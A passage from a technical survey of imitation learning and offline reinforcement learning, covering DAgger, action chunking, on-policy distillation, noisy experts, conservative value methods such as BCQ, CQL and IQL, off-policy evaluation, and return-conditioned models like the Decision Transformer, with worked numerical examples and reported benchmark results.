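where $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can cost once the expert takes over, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with the horizon. The extra cost is therefore linear in $H$ for recoverable tasks, where the bound for plain cloning is quadratic.

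The proof treats each round as a test that depends on the latest policy. A learning method has *no regret* if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. If each policy's error is measured on the states it reached itself, the average of these errors then approaches $\varepsilon_N$ or less, and at least one policy is no worse than the average. Deep networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, so for them the guarantee is only a guide. The guarantee is also weak if no candidate policy can imitate the expert well in the new states, because $\varepsilon_N$ is then large.

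Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Plain cloning did not improve with more human laps, because the laps were all much alike. The DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never fell off after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A clone of it often got stuck against an obstacle. DAgger's data included these situations, and its policies learned to get free. They did slightly better when the expert controlled half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Ross and colleagues suggest that without this help, too much of the early data came from Mario being stuck in the same place.

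Both learners used linear functions of the image, which probably could not reproduce their experts exactly. Foster and colleagues' result that consulting the expert brings no improvement in the worst case assumes that at least one candidate policy can reproduce the expert exactly. DAgger also needs a task that can restart after a failure, and the game allowed this by putting the kart back on the track after each fall.

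### Disturbing the expert

An expert who never makes mistakes will still demonstrate recovery if something else disturbs the system. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed a simple way to create such disturbances, in which the machine adds a small random amount to each of the expert's actions before carrying it out. The log records the action the expert intended, so it shows the disturbed state together with the right response. With this noise, the two systems of Simchowitz and colleagues that otherwise produce identical expert logs would produce different ones.

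The theorem covers systems that may be unstable when nobody acts, as long as the expert keeps them stable and the dynamics and policies are smooth. If half of the demonstrations contain noise, the learner's squared deviation from the expert's trajectory, summed over the task, is at most proportional to the horizon times its error on the demonstrations. Without the noise, the deviation could grow exponentially with the horizon.

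Random noise works without knowing the learner's weaknesses because it enters the system through the actions, just as a policy's mistakes do. Noise therefore moves the system most in the directions where mistakes grow fastest, so those directions get the most data. The undisturbed demonstrations are still necessary because noise in a nonlinear system also shifts the typical trajectory, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs can learn the shifted one.

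Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using trained networks as experts. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, sufficiently strong noise improved cloning about as much as DAgger did, with only one round of data collection. The strongest noise in one test changed each joint command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. At that level, training on the intended actions still worked well, but training on the noisy actions gave very poor results. On Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped body, noise helped reliably while DAgger sometimes lagged, perhaps because its early policies performed badly and filled the data with unhelpful states. The Humanoid plot has no error bars, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

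The method needs control over the machine while the expert is using it, and a place where random actions do no harm. Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in all directions may not suit robots that do very delicate work.

### Acting in short blocks

The other method Zhang and colleagues analysed, *action chunking*, leaves the demonstrations unchanged. The policy observes the state once, predicts a block of actions and carries out several of them before observing the state again.

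This can help because frequent feedback is what makes a clone's errors grow in a system that is stable by itself. The clone sees a small deviation, responds wrongly, sees a larger deviation and responds wrongly again. During a block it does not respond at all, and the deviation dies away. Suppose deviations shrink by 10% per step when nobody reacts to them, and a wrong reaction multiplies them by up to five. After 16 steps a deviation has shrunk to 19% of its size, so even the worst reaction leaves it smaller than it was at the start of the block. (These numbers only illustrate the idea. The theorem has its own constants.)

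Zhang and colleagues proved that in stable systems, if the blocks of actions are long enough, the learner's total squared deviation is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The required block length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. The proof also requires each block to be what some smooth policy would do in a simulated system that the policy keeps stable. The simulation need not resemble the real system.

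Many robot arms meet the stability condition, because the policy only chooses positions for the hand and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. In a simulated tool-hanging task, carrying out longer blocks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting long blocks but replanning at every step helped much less. HalfCheetah has no such controller and is unstable without feedback, and chunking made performance collapse on that task.

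### Do blocks help by limiting compounding error?

Robots often do better with blocks, but that doesn't show why. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that blocks mainly make up for a policy's short memory. Most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while a human demonstrator remembers what has already happened. A policy that copies a pause, for example, can't tell from two frames how long it has been waiting. If it makes a new decision at every step, it may wait forever, whereas a block carries it through to the next movement.

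To separate the two explanations, Zeng and colleagues trained policies to fit a leg to a table in simulation. Each policy received two frames and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of those actions it carried out before receiving new frames. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With demonstrations from a scripted expert that used only the last two states, one action worked best. When the researchers added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script, an intermediate number was best again. Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between human experts and experts without memory.

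They then reduced compounding error directly, using a form of DAgger in which a person picks the moment when a failed attempt went wrong and the expert takes over from there. If blocks helped mainly by limiting compounding error, these corrections should have helped policies with short blocks most. After three rounds of 40 corrections each, the best block length was slightly shorter for the expert without memory and not noticeably different for the expert with hidden plans. The corrections fixed missed insertions, but the robot still aligned the leg over and over without inserting it. For the expert with hidden plans, the corrections came from the same expert and contained the same pauses, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of compounding error.

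Compounding error did matter when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even the clone of the expert without memory did best with blocks of four steps. With 200 or more, adding data changed the best block length only a little. The shortage of data may explain why blocks helped in the tool-hanging task, where Zhang and colleagues used 100 demonstrations or fewer and an expert that relied only on the current state. Zeng and colleagues also point out that this expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping only its successes may have made the demonstrations depend on history.

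Giving the policy more memory removed the advantage of blocks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden plans, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and replanned at least every three steps succeeded in up to 93.2% of attempts. The best two-frame policy used blocks of six and reached 90.6%. Longer memory brings back the risk that a policy will copy its own past actions, which is one reason developers have kept memory short.

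### A teacher that grades the student's text

*On-policy distillation* applies DAgger's idea to language models. The expert is a second model, called the teacher, which can easily score any text. Developers use the method late in training, usually after supervised fine-tuning, and the teacher has often already been trained with rewards.

In the version described in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the student $\pi_\theta$ writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The teacher does not write anything. It only computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens, and the token's score is

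$$r_k = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.9. If both give it 0.5, the score is zero. The average of the negated score over the student's own samples is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero only when student and teacher agree. Training with these scores uses reinforcement learning methods, but the scores don't measure whether the answer is right.

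In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. On-policy distillation can therefore teach a student to recover from a mistake only where the teacher, continuing from the student's text, would correct it.

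The Qwen team compared two ways to continue training a student model after ordinary distillation, in which the student copies text that a teacher model wrote. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the results, which are scores on a 2024 mathematics competition.

| Further training | Score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

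In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 60% to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that reaching 70% by copying the teacher's text would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lab got this estimate by extending a trend line, not from a completed run.

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it towards its own earlier version. The model lost all its gains. Distilling it towards a larger teacher from the same family lowered its performance to the same level, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than the student. The student learns to behave like the teacher, regardless of either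 model's score.

Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's scores become less reliable further into the student's text, and that training instability starts at the late tokens and spreads back to earlier ones. A long text by the student can fall outside the teacher's training data, much as the lane's edge falls outside a cloned driver's. When the two models were too different at the start, starting with supervised training of the student on the teacher's own text helped.

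### Learning from an expert who makes mistakes

On-policy distillation often beats copying in practice, which is puzzling if cloning is already as good as any method in the worst case. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer an explanation based on faulty experts. They suppose that a clean expert $\pi^*$ exists but that the learner only ever sees

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

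At each step, a noise source $\nu$ replaces the expert's action with probability $\eta$. The goal is to train a learner that performs as well as the expert does without noise.

They proved that the number of recorded trajectories an offline learner needs can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, and that in the hardest problems no offline method can avoid exponential growth. The table gives the value of this factor.

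| Share of wrong actions | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 24,000 |
| 5% | 190 | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |

A task with a single correct path shows why. Suppose any wrong action leaves the path permanently. If the expert's actions are wrong 1% of the time, only about one recorded trajectory in 23,000 is still on the path after 1,000 steps, so the log contains almost no data on the last decisions. A learner that can question the expert avoids this problem because, once it has learned the early steps, it can reach the late ones itself and ask there. The expert's answer is right 99% of the time, so repeating the question a few times is enough to identify the correct action.

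For the interactive case, Sriraman and colleagues give a method that requires the noise to be known, and its number of rounds grows at most with the square of the horizon. Another method works without knowledge of the noise if the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread over many actions. Its number of rounds does not depend on the horizon. Both results assume that the clean expert is among the candidate policies.

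These results agree with the favourable results for clean experts. When $\eta$ is zero, the factor is 1 and cloning again has no explicit dependence on the horizon. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning reproduces the distribution that generated the log, and this still holds when $\eta$ is not zero. But that distribution then includes the mistakes, so a policy can match it closely and still be far from the clean expert at the end of a long task. Noise much rarer than one action per task has little effect, as the first row of the table shows.

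Random actions help in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues because the log records the intended action and the expert brings the system back afterwards. They do harm here because the log records the mistake itself, and in the worst case nothing brings the system back.

Sriraman and colleagues tested small transformers on adding 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. When the expert made no errors, most methods worked and cloning learned fastest. The researchers then gave the expert a 20% chance of an error at each token and made everything after the first error random. Cloning learned nothing, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions, so interaction alone was not enough. Their variant of distillation reached perfect accuracy. It differs from the standard method mainly in that the student always writes its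 most likely token during training instead of sampling one. The test was extreme, since fewer than one in 1,000 of the expert's runs would get through even 31 tokens without an error.

### Asking for help when unsure

The interactive methods above let the learner make mistakes in training and later stop asking the human what to do. If a mistake can't be undone, the learner should ask before it acts, and it may never be safe to stop asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for this situation, in which the environment never restarts and the right action may depend on the whole history.

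The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it considers only the leading models. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all likelier models. For each action $a$, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any leading model $m$ gives it, and acts with those probabilities. The probability left over,

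$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_m \pi_m(a \mid s)$$

is its chance of handing the decision to the demonstrator. Suppose one model gives "left" 90% and "right" 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If the models agree, it never asks.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is finite, so requests become rare, although they may never end. If $w$ is the starting weight of the true demonstrator model, that model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. While it does, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action. Events that are sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator therefore remain unlikely under the imitator, however bad they are.

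In one simulation, the imitator helps a travel agent choose restaurants for three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator has a list of about half a million models. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times. No client left in any of 20 runs.

The proven bounds are far weaker than this performance. The simulation used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, and the bound on requests contains the factor $\alpha^{-3}$, or $10^{42}$, so it does not rule out a request at every step. The bound on bad events is even weaker, because at this setting it constrains only events whose probability under the demonstrator is below $e^{-10^{14}}$, which in practice means events the demonstrator would never cause.

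The guarantee also assumes that the list includes the true demonstrator, that the designer can set $\alpha$ well below the true demonstrator's starting weight, and that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. The demonstrator must also be available whenever the imitator asks. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is often unrealistic to assume the true demonstrator is on the list, since no computational model matches a person exactly. If all the leading models are wrong in the same way, as in the ensembles that Rocha and colleagues tested, their predictions agree and the imitator acts without asking.

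## Choosing actions by values learned from a log

Unlike imitation, offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the people in the log, so it has to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. The log doesn't contain those outcomes, so a network extrapolates them from the logged data. The method then chooses the action with the highest estimate, which may be highest only because the network overestimated it.

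### The maximum over untried actions

Most of these methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The classic way to fit it is *Q-learning*. For each log entry, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The log supplies $r$ and $s'$, but the last term is the network's own current estimate. The maximum is taken over every possible action in $s'$, although the log usually contains only one action there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values this produces for actions missing from the data. These estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum tends to select the ones that are too high.

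Suppose ten actions in $s'$ are untried and all have a true value of 0. The network's estimates are off by independent random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. That bias enters the value of the previous state, then the value of the state before it, and so on. If every update added the same bias, at a discount of 0.99 the total would approach

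$$1.54 \times (0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots) = 1.54 \times 99 \approx 152$$

If the reward per step is at most 1, the best possible return is only 100. In practice, similar actions tend to share errors, and a recorded action that is clearly better than the rest can have the highest estimated value, which limits the bias.

Fitting the target more closely doesn't help, because the target contains the error. An agent that could act would try the overrated action and see its true result, but an agent learning only from a fixed log never gets that correction.

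The overrated actions tend to lie at the extremes. ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, so a value that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the recorded actions in standard datasets with the actions that had the highest estimated value. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible, and the highest-valued actions averaged 0.95. On three other datasets, the recorded average was 0.81 to 0.84, and the highest-valued actions averaged 0.98 or more. Layer normalisation made almost no difference.

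### Two agents, one dataset

Fujimoto's team showed the practical effect with two Hopper agents. Both used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates values and another learns actions that maximise them. Both trained on the same growing dataset, but only the first agent chose the actions that went into it. The second did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Training on a large, varied log from an earlier agent didn't solve the problem. An agent trained on a log of expert behaviour soon learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, and failed.

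*Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019) reports a similar failure with a different algorithm, which never learned to run well from successful demonstrations of the simulated runner HalfCheetah. Increasing the log from 10,000 to 100,000 samples did not help. Cloning is a natural choice for such data, so here searching for reward made good data less useful.

### Restricting the choice to recorded actions

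Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), takes the maximum in the target over only the actions the log contains for $s'$. They proved that, in a deterministic environment with finitely many states and a log of complete trajectories, the resulting policy, starting from any state in the log, does at least as well as the policy that produced the log.

With continuous actions the same state rarely occurs twice, so the practical version uses a generative network, trained on the data, to propose $n$ actions like those people took in similar states. A second network adjusts each action slightly, and the method takes the action with the highest estimated value. This is equivalent to cloning when there is one proposal and no adjustment, and it becomes Q-learning as the number of proposals and the size of the adjustments grow without limit.

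In the 2018 experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the policy that collected the data on every task, although cloning was better on pure expert data. BCQ did best relative to that policy when the policy was an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods also did worse than the data-collecting policy on Atari games, and that a version of BCQ for discrete actions outperformed them.

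BCQ misses any good action that nobody tried, and it can also miss good actions that are rare in the log. Kumar describes a corridor where the recorded policy took the wrong one of two actions 90% of the time. If BCQ drew ten proposals in those proportions, all ten would be wrong 35% of the time. Kumar's alternative, BEAR, lets the policy choose any action with a non-negligible probability in the data. This is enough to recover the best policy in the corridor, whereas a policy made to match the recorded proportions would almost never reach the end of a long corridor.

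### Lowering the value of unsupported actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the choice of actions open and changed the values instead. Their method, CQL, minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

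The second term is the usual fit to the target. In the first term, the logarithm of the sum is close to the highest value in the state, so training lowers high values and raises the value of the recorded action. Suppose a state has two actions with values 5 and 1. Before multiplying by $\alpha$, the penalty is 0.02 if the recorded action is the one with value 5, and 4.02 if it is the one with value 1.

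This penalty is the behaviour-cloning loss, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, for a policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The number $\alpha$ therefore sets how much weight training gives to imitation relative to seeking reward.

Setting values low where the data are thin is called *pessimism*. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, the predicted value of the learned policy is at most its true value. The proof covers tables of values, linear functions and some networks, but not deep networks in general. Their measurements agreed with the proof. On a Hopper dataset from a mediocre policy and an expert, CQL's prediction was 43 below the policy's true return. Training two value networks and using the lower estimate, a common safeguard, gave a prediction 3.7 million too high. With 20 networks, the prediction was still about 24,000 too high.

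Penalising untried actions lowers the value of good ones along with bad ones. It also favours recorded actions regardless of their quality. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random behaviour on two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew.

### Learning without untried actions

The third method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), never evaluates an unrecorded action while it learns values. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the maximum with a statistic of the recorded actions, called an *expectile*. It is the number $V(s)$ that minimises

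$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\,\big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) > V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the expectile is the ordinary average. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. If half the people in a state took an action worth 10 and half took one worth 0, the average is 5 and the expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is 9. If only one in ten took the better action, the expectile drops to 5, so IQL undervalues states where good choices were rare.

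The target for $Q(s,a)$ is then $r + \gamma V(s')$. $Q$ averages over the next states that an action led to, and $V$ then gives more weight to the better actions. Keeping the two separate prevents the method from overrating an action that happened to lead to a good state. Finally, the method trains a policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. At $\beta = 3$, an action whose value is 1 above $V(s)$ counts about 20 times as much as one whose value equals $V(s)$.

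The table gives average scores from the CQL and IQL papers, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Both teams ran their own tests of behavioral cloning and got quite different results.

| Task | Cloning, 2020 test | Cloning, 2021 test | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, human operators | 38.4 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 53.3 |
| Robot hand with a pen, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 63.9 | 37.5 | 71.5 |
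| Four-legged robot in mazes | 20.0 | 16.7 | 50.6 | 63.0 |

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL was the only method to beat cloning on the human data. That advantage disappears in the first two rows against the stronger cloning results from 2021, although a second version of CQL scored 55.8 on the pen task. IQL stays slightly ahead of cloning in those rows. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that most reinforcement learning methods perform about as well as imitation on such tasks.

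The mazes are different because the logs for the larger ones contain few or no good complete routes for cloning to copy. A method that estimates values can still work back from the goal through pieces of different trajectories. Estimating values is most useful when the log contains the parts of a good solution but no trajectory that combines them.

### How much weight to give the estimates

Results in recent work are still sensitive to the balance between estimated value and imitation. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) studies TD3+BC, a simple method whose policy maximises estimated value minus a penalty for distance from the recorded actions. The paper varies the weight $T$ on estimated value, using nine datasets of simulated robot locomotion. It also tests a chain of four policies, in which the first stays near the data and each later one stays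 near the policy before it. The table gives average scores.

| Weight on estimated value | TD3+BC | Chain of four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

TD3+BC's score fell by more than two thirds when its policy was constrained less closely to the data, so extrapolation error remains a problem for this kind of method in 2026. The chain of policies still worked with much more weight on the learned values, but it too eventually failed. Its advantage may not come from updating the reference policy at each step. When Choi and colleagues constrained every later policy to stay close to the first one instead, scores rose on some tasks and fell on others, and the average hardly changed.

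They also trained policies on value functions from IQL. On two expert datasets, at $T = 1.5$, weighted cloning kept a high return while a policy that maximised the same kind of value function directly failed. Learning values only from recorded actions therefore doesn't make those values safe to maximise afterwards. (The same $T$ does not allow the same amount of movement in both methods, so this is not an even comparison.)

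The 2025 work on extreme actions changed how the value network extrapolates. The network learned to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, far outside the robot's range, so that its estimates tend to fall as actions move away from the data.

### When unfamiliar states are the larger obstacle

All these remedies address unfamiliar actions in recorded states. Once deployed, the policy also encounters unfamiliar states, as a behavior-cloned policy does. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) found that these unfamiliar states were often what limited performance.

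One study measured how far the actions of trained IQL (implicit Q-learning) policies differed from those of strong expert policies. It measured this error on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same log, and the states the policy reached itself. The policies then continued training with new experience on six tasks. In many of these tasks, performance improved and the error on the policy's own states fell, while the other two errors stayed flat. The offline policies had apparently already learned about as much as they could about recorded states. Of the three errors, the one on the policy's own states best predicted performance.

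They advise collecting varied data even if its quality is somewhat lower. Adding noise to an expert's actions during data collection generally improved performance, because the log then covered more of the states the policy would later reach. This fits the earlier result that noise can help cloning. It doesn't contradict CQL's losses on random data, since a noisy expert still spends its time near useful states.

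Park and colleagues also found that developers often fail to make full use of a good value function. Maximising value with a penalty for leaving the data matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 comparisons, and on one set of varied exploratory data it scored 191 to weighted cloning's 99. Weighted cloning can only blend recorded actions, while direct maximisation can go somewhat beyond them. However, Park and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each case. A poor balance between value and penalty can lead to failures like those Choi's team found on expert data.

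Overestimation still matters despite these findings, because the value-learning methods in the study, including IQL, already avoid evaluating unrecorded actions during training. Unfamiliar states become the main obstacle once a method has dealt with the worst extrapolation errors.

### Sensible behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can strongly affect behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used datasets from Hopper, where the task is to move forward quickly without falling. They replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards before training policies on them. The resulting policies often did better than both the policy that collected the data and a clone of it, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. The effect appeared with several algorithms, including CQL and IQL,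 on dozens of datasets.

A small grid world, in which the agent should reach a key and avoid lava, shows how this can happen. In the log, every trajectory that touches lava stops at once, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. If all rewards are set to zero, a pessimistic method still gives a very low value to anything beyond the end of a recorded trajectory, so a path is worth 0 if it stays within the data and less if it leaves. The best policy is therefore the one that can continue longest without leaving the data, and it leads to the key. A clone fails because it also copies the steps that led to lava.

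In effect, a sufficiently pessimistic method maximises whatever reward it is given while staying within the recorded states and actions. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. They proved that a policy learned this way from a wrong reward is near-optimal if the data are biased so that every policy that stays within them and does well under the wrong reward also does well under the true one. The learned policy behaves safely if the data contain only safe states.

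The bias can also favour the wrong behaviour, and Li's team warn that even the right reward would not then correct it. This could happen when recording stops as soon as someone succeeds but continues while they fail. If the method treats the end of a recording as the edge of the data, its pessimism will bias it towards failure.

This complicates the advice to collect varied data. Wider coverage lets a policy find better behaviour when the reward is correct, but a wrong reward can also do more harm. Benchmark scores are harder to interpret too, because a good score may come from how the data were collected rather than from the method's use of reward. Li's team recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, to measure how much the data alone contribute.

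### Estimating performance without a trial

A developer with only a log cannot reliably predict how well a new policy will do if it takes actions that the log doesn't contain. Suppose no driver in the log ever overtook on a certain bend. The road beyond might always be clear, or there might always be an oncoming lorry. The log would be the same in either case, so any calculation based on it would give the same result for a policy that overtakes there, and that result would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

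If a new policy takes only recorded actions, its performance can in principle be estimated from the log, but the log may need to be enormous. One method weights each recorded trajectory by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the policy that produced the log. If human drivers chose evenly between two actions at every step and the new policy always takes one particular action, only about one recorded trajectory in a million matches the new policy for 20 steps.

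*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids this by learning a value function for the finished policy. Its target uses the policy's own action instead of the maximum, but that action may still be one that nobody took. Training has also selected the policy for high estimated values, so any errors shared by the value functions used in training and evaluation will make the policy look better than it is. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the main earlier study of this approach found substantial overestimation in several domains. The evaluation method also had its own settings to tune, which required trial runs.

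Settings matter because developers have to choose them before deploying a policy. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found five changes to IQL's implementation, such as a different learning rate for the policy, that each cut its total score by 14% to 17%. The weight in TD3+BC makes a far larger difference. Fellows and colleagues report that researchers usually tune such settings by running policies in the real environment or simulator, often without documenting it. Published scores may therefore overstate what a developer could achieve with the log alone.

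Their method, SOReL, trains an ensemble of models of the environment on the log, then trains a policy to do well across them. It forecasts the policy's return as the median across the models and uses the spread to estimate the uncertainty. On simulated robots, the forecast's average error was less than a quarter of fitted Q evaluation's, and the true return fell within the predicted range once the team had calibrated the models. The forecast still depends on the models disagreeing wherever the log has no data, but the ensembles that Rocha's team tested sometimes agreed on wrong answers.

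## Asking a model for better results than its data show

A cloned policy repeats people's good and bad decisions in roughly the proportions in which they made them. Developers can push it towards the good ones by making the model's high-reward trajectories more likely and its low-reward ones less likely. But the trajectories come from the model, so behaviour to which it wrongly assigns some probability may also become more likely, by an amount that depends on the method.

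### Requesting a high return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) introduced a return-conditioned transformer. In use, the operator sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as the model earns it. The model chooses its next action based on the remaining return.

In a small demonstration, researchers trained the model on 1,000 random walks on a graph with 20 nodes. They tilted its own predictions of the return towards shorter routes, and it found routes close to the shortest possible. About 16% of these routes were new combinations of recorded pieces. On nine datasets from simulated robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on the scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain cloning.

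Much of this gain may come from selecting good data. Chen and colleagues also trained models to imitate only the best 10% of the data, ranked by return. These models averaged 56.7 on the eight robot datasets in that comparison, and the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. Selection worked badly on Atari games, where there was much less data. In Breakout it scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, probably because the transformer also learned from the poor episodes.

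### Requests beyond the data

With unlimited data, a return-conditioned model would learn the following rule, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive from Bayes' theorem:

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \pi_E(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

The fraction compares how often action $a$ led to return $R$ with how often any action did. If nobody ever achieved $R$, the fraction is zero divided by zero. The network still produces an action, but the data don't determine which.

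Chen and colleagues were fairly optimistic about such requests. In two of their four Atari games, they set the target at about five times the highest return in the data, and they report that on Seaquest the model could sometimes extrapolate beyond the best episode in its data.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current state and the operator's target for average reward per step. They asked both for an expert's return on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner.

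| Source of the data | RvS | Decision Transformer | RvS with their correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mediocre policy | 16.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| The training history of a mediocre policy | −0.4 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| A mediocre policy and an expert | 83.4 | 87.2 | 91.1 |

RvS did well when the data included an expert, but in the second row it did no better than random actions. Its results generally followed the target return up to about the best return in the data, but often fell sharply for higher targets.

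The Decision Transformer's stability doesn't show that it can achieve the requested return, because it receives that return as a separate token, which its attention layers can ignore. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the return with the state so that the model couldn't ignore it, its performance also dropped when the requested return was high. Their correction gives high-return trajectories more weight and trains RvS to repeat the actions of the best ones when the requested return exceeds any in the data. This prevents the collapse, but a score of 40 is still far below the expert's 100.

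Other tests showed similar limits. In *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024), a Decision Transformer that also learned from its own experience sometimes failed catastrophically when asked for twice the best possible return. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes a simple test in which the model struggled to find a better action that was missing from its data, while methods using a learned value function could select one. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that in a maze task the model's own history was outside the range of the data for long stretches.

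### Lucky results

A model can also fall short of a requested return that does occur in the data. Suppose action A always returns 0.99, while action B returns 1 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. The people in the data chose each action half the time and averaged 0.5. If the operator asks for a return of 1, the model always chooses B, because only B ever returned 1. But B still has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of returning 1, so the model's average falls to 0.01. This is one of several examples from Brandfonbrener and colleagues in which unlimited data would not help.

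Even when the environment has no randomness, the data need enough trajectories with the requested return. In another example from the same paper, the model prefers the better opening move only if the operator requests a return that almost no recorded trajectory reached. Learning this preference in a task of $H$ steps takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ trajectories, or ten billion for 20 steps. A method that estimates values avoids this problem because it learns from individual steps.

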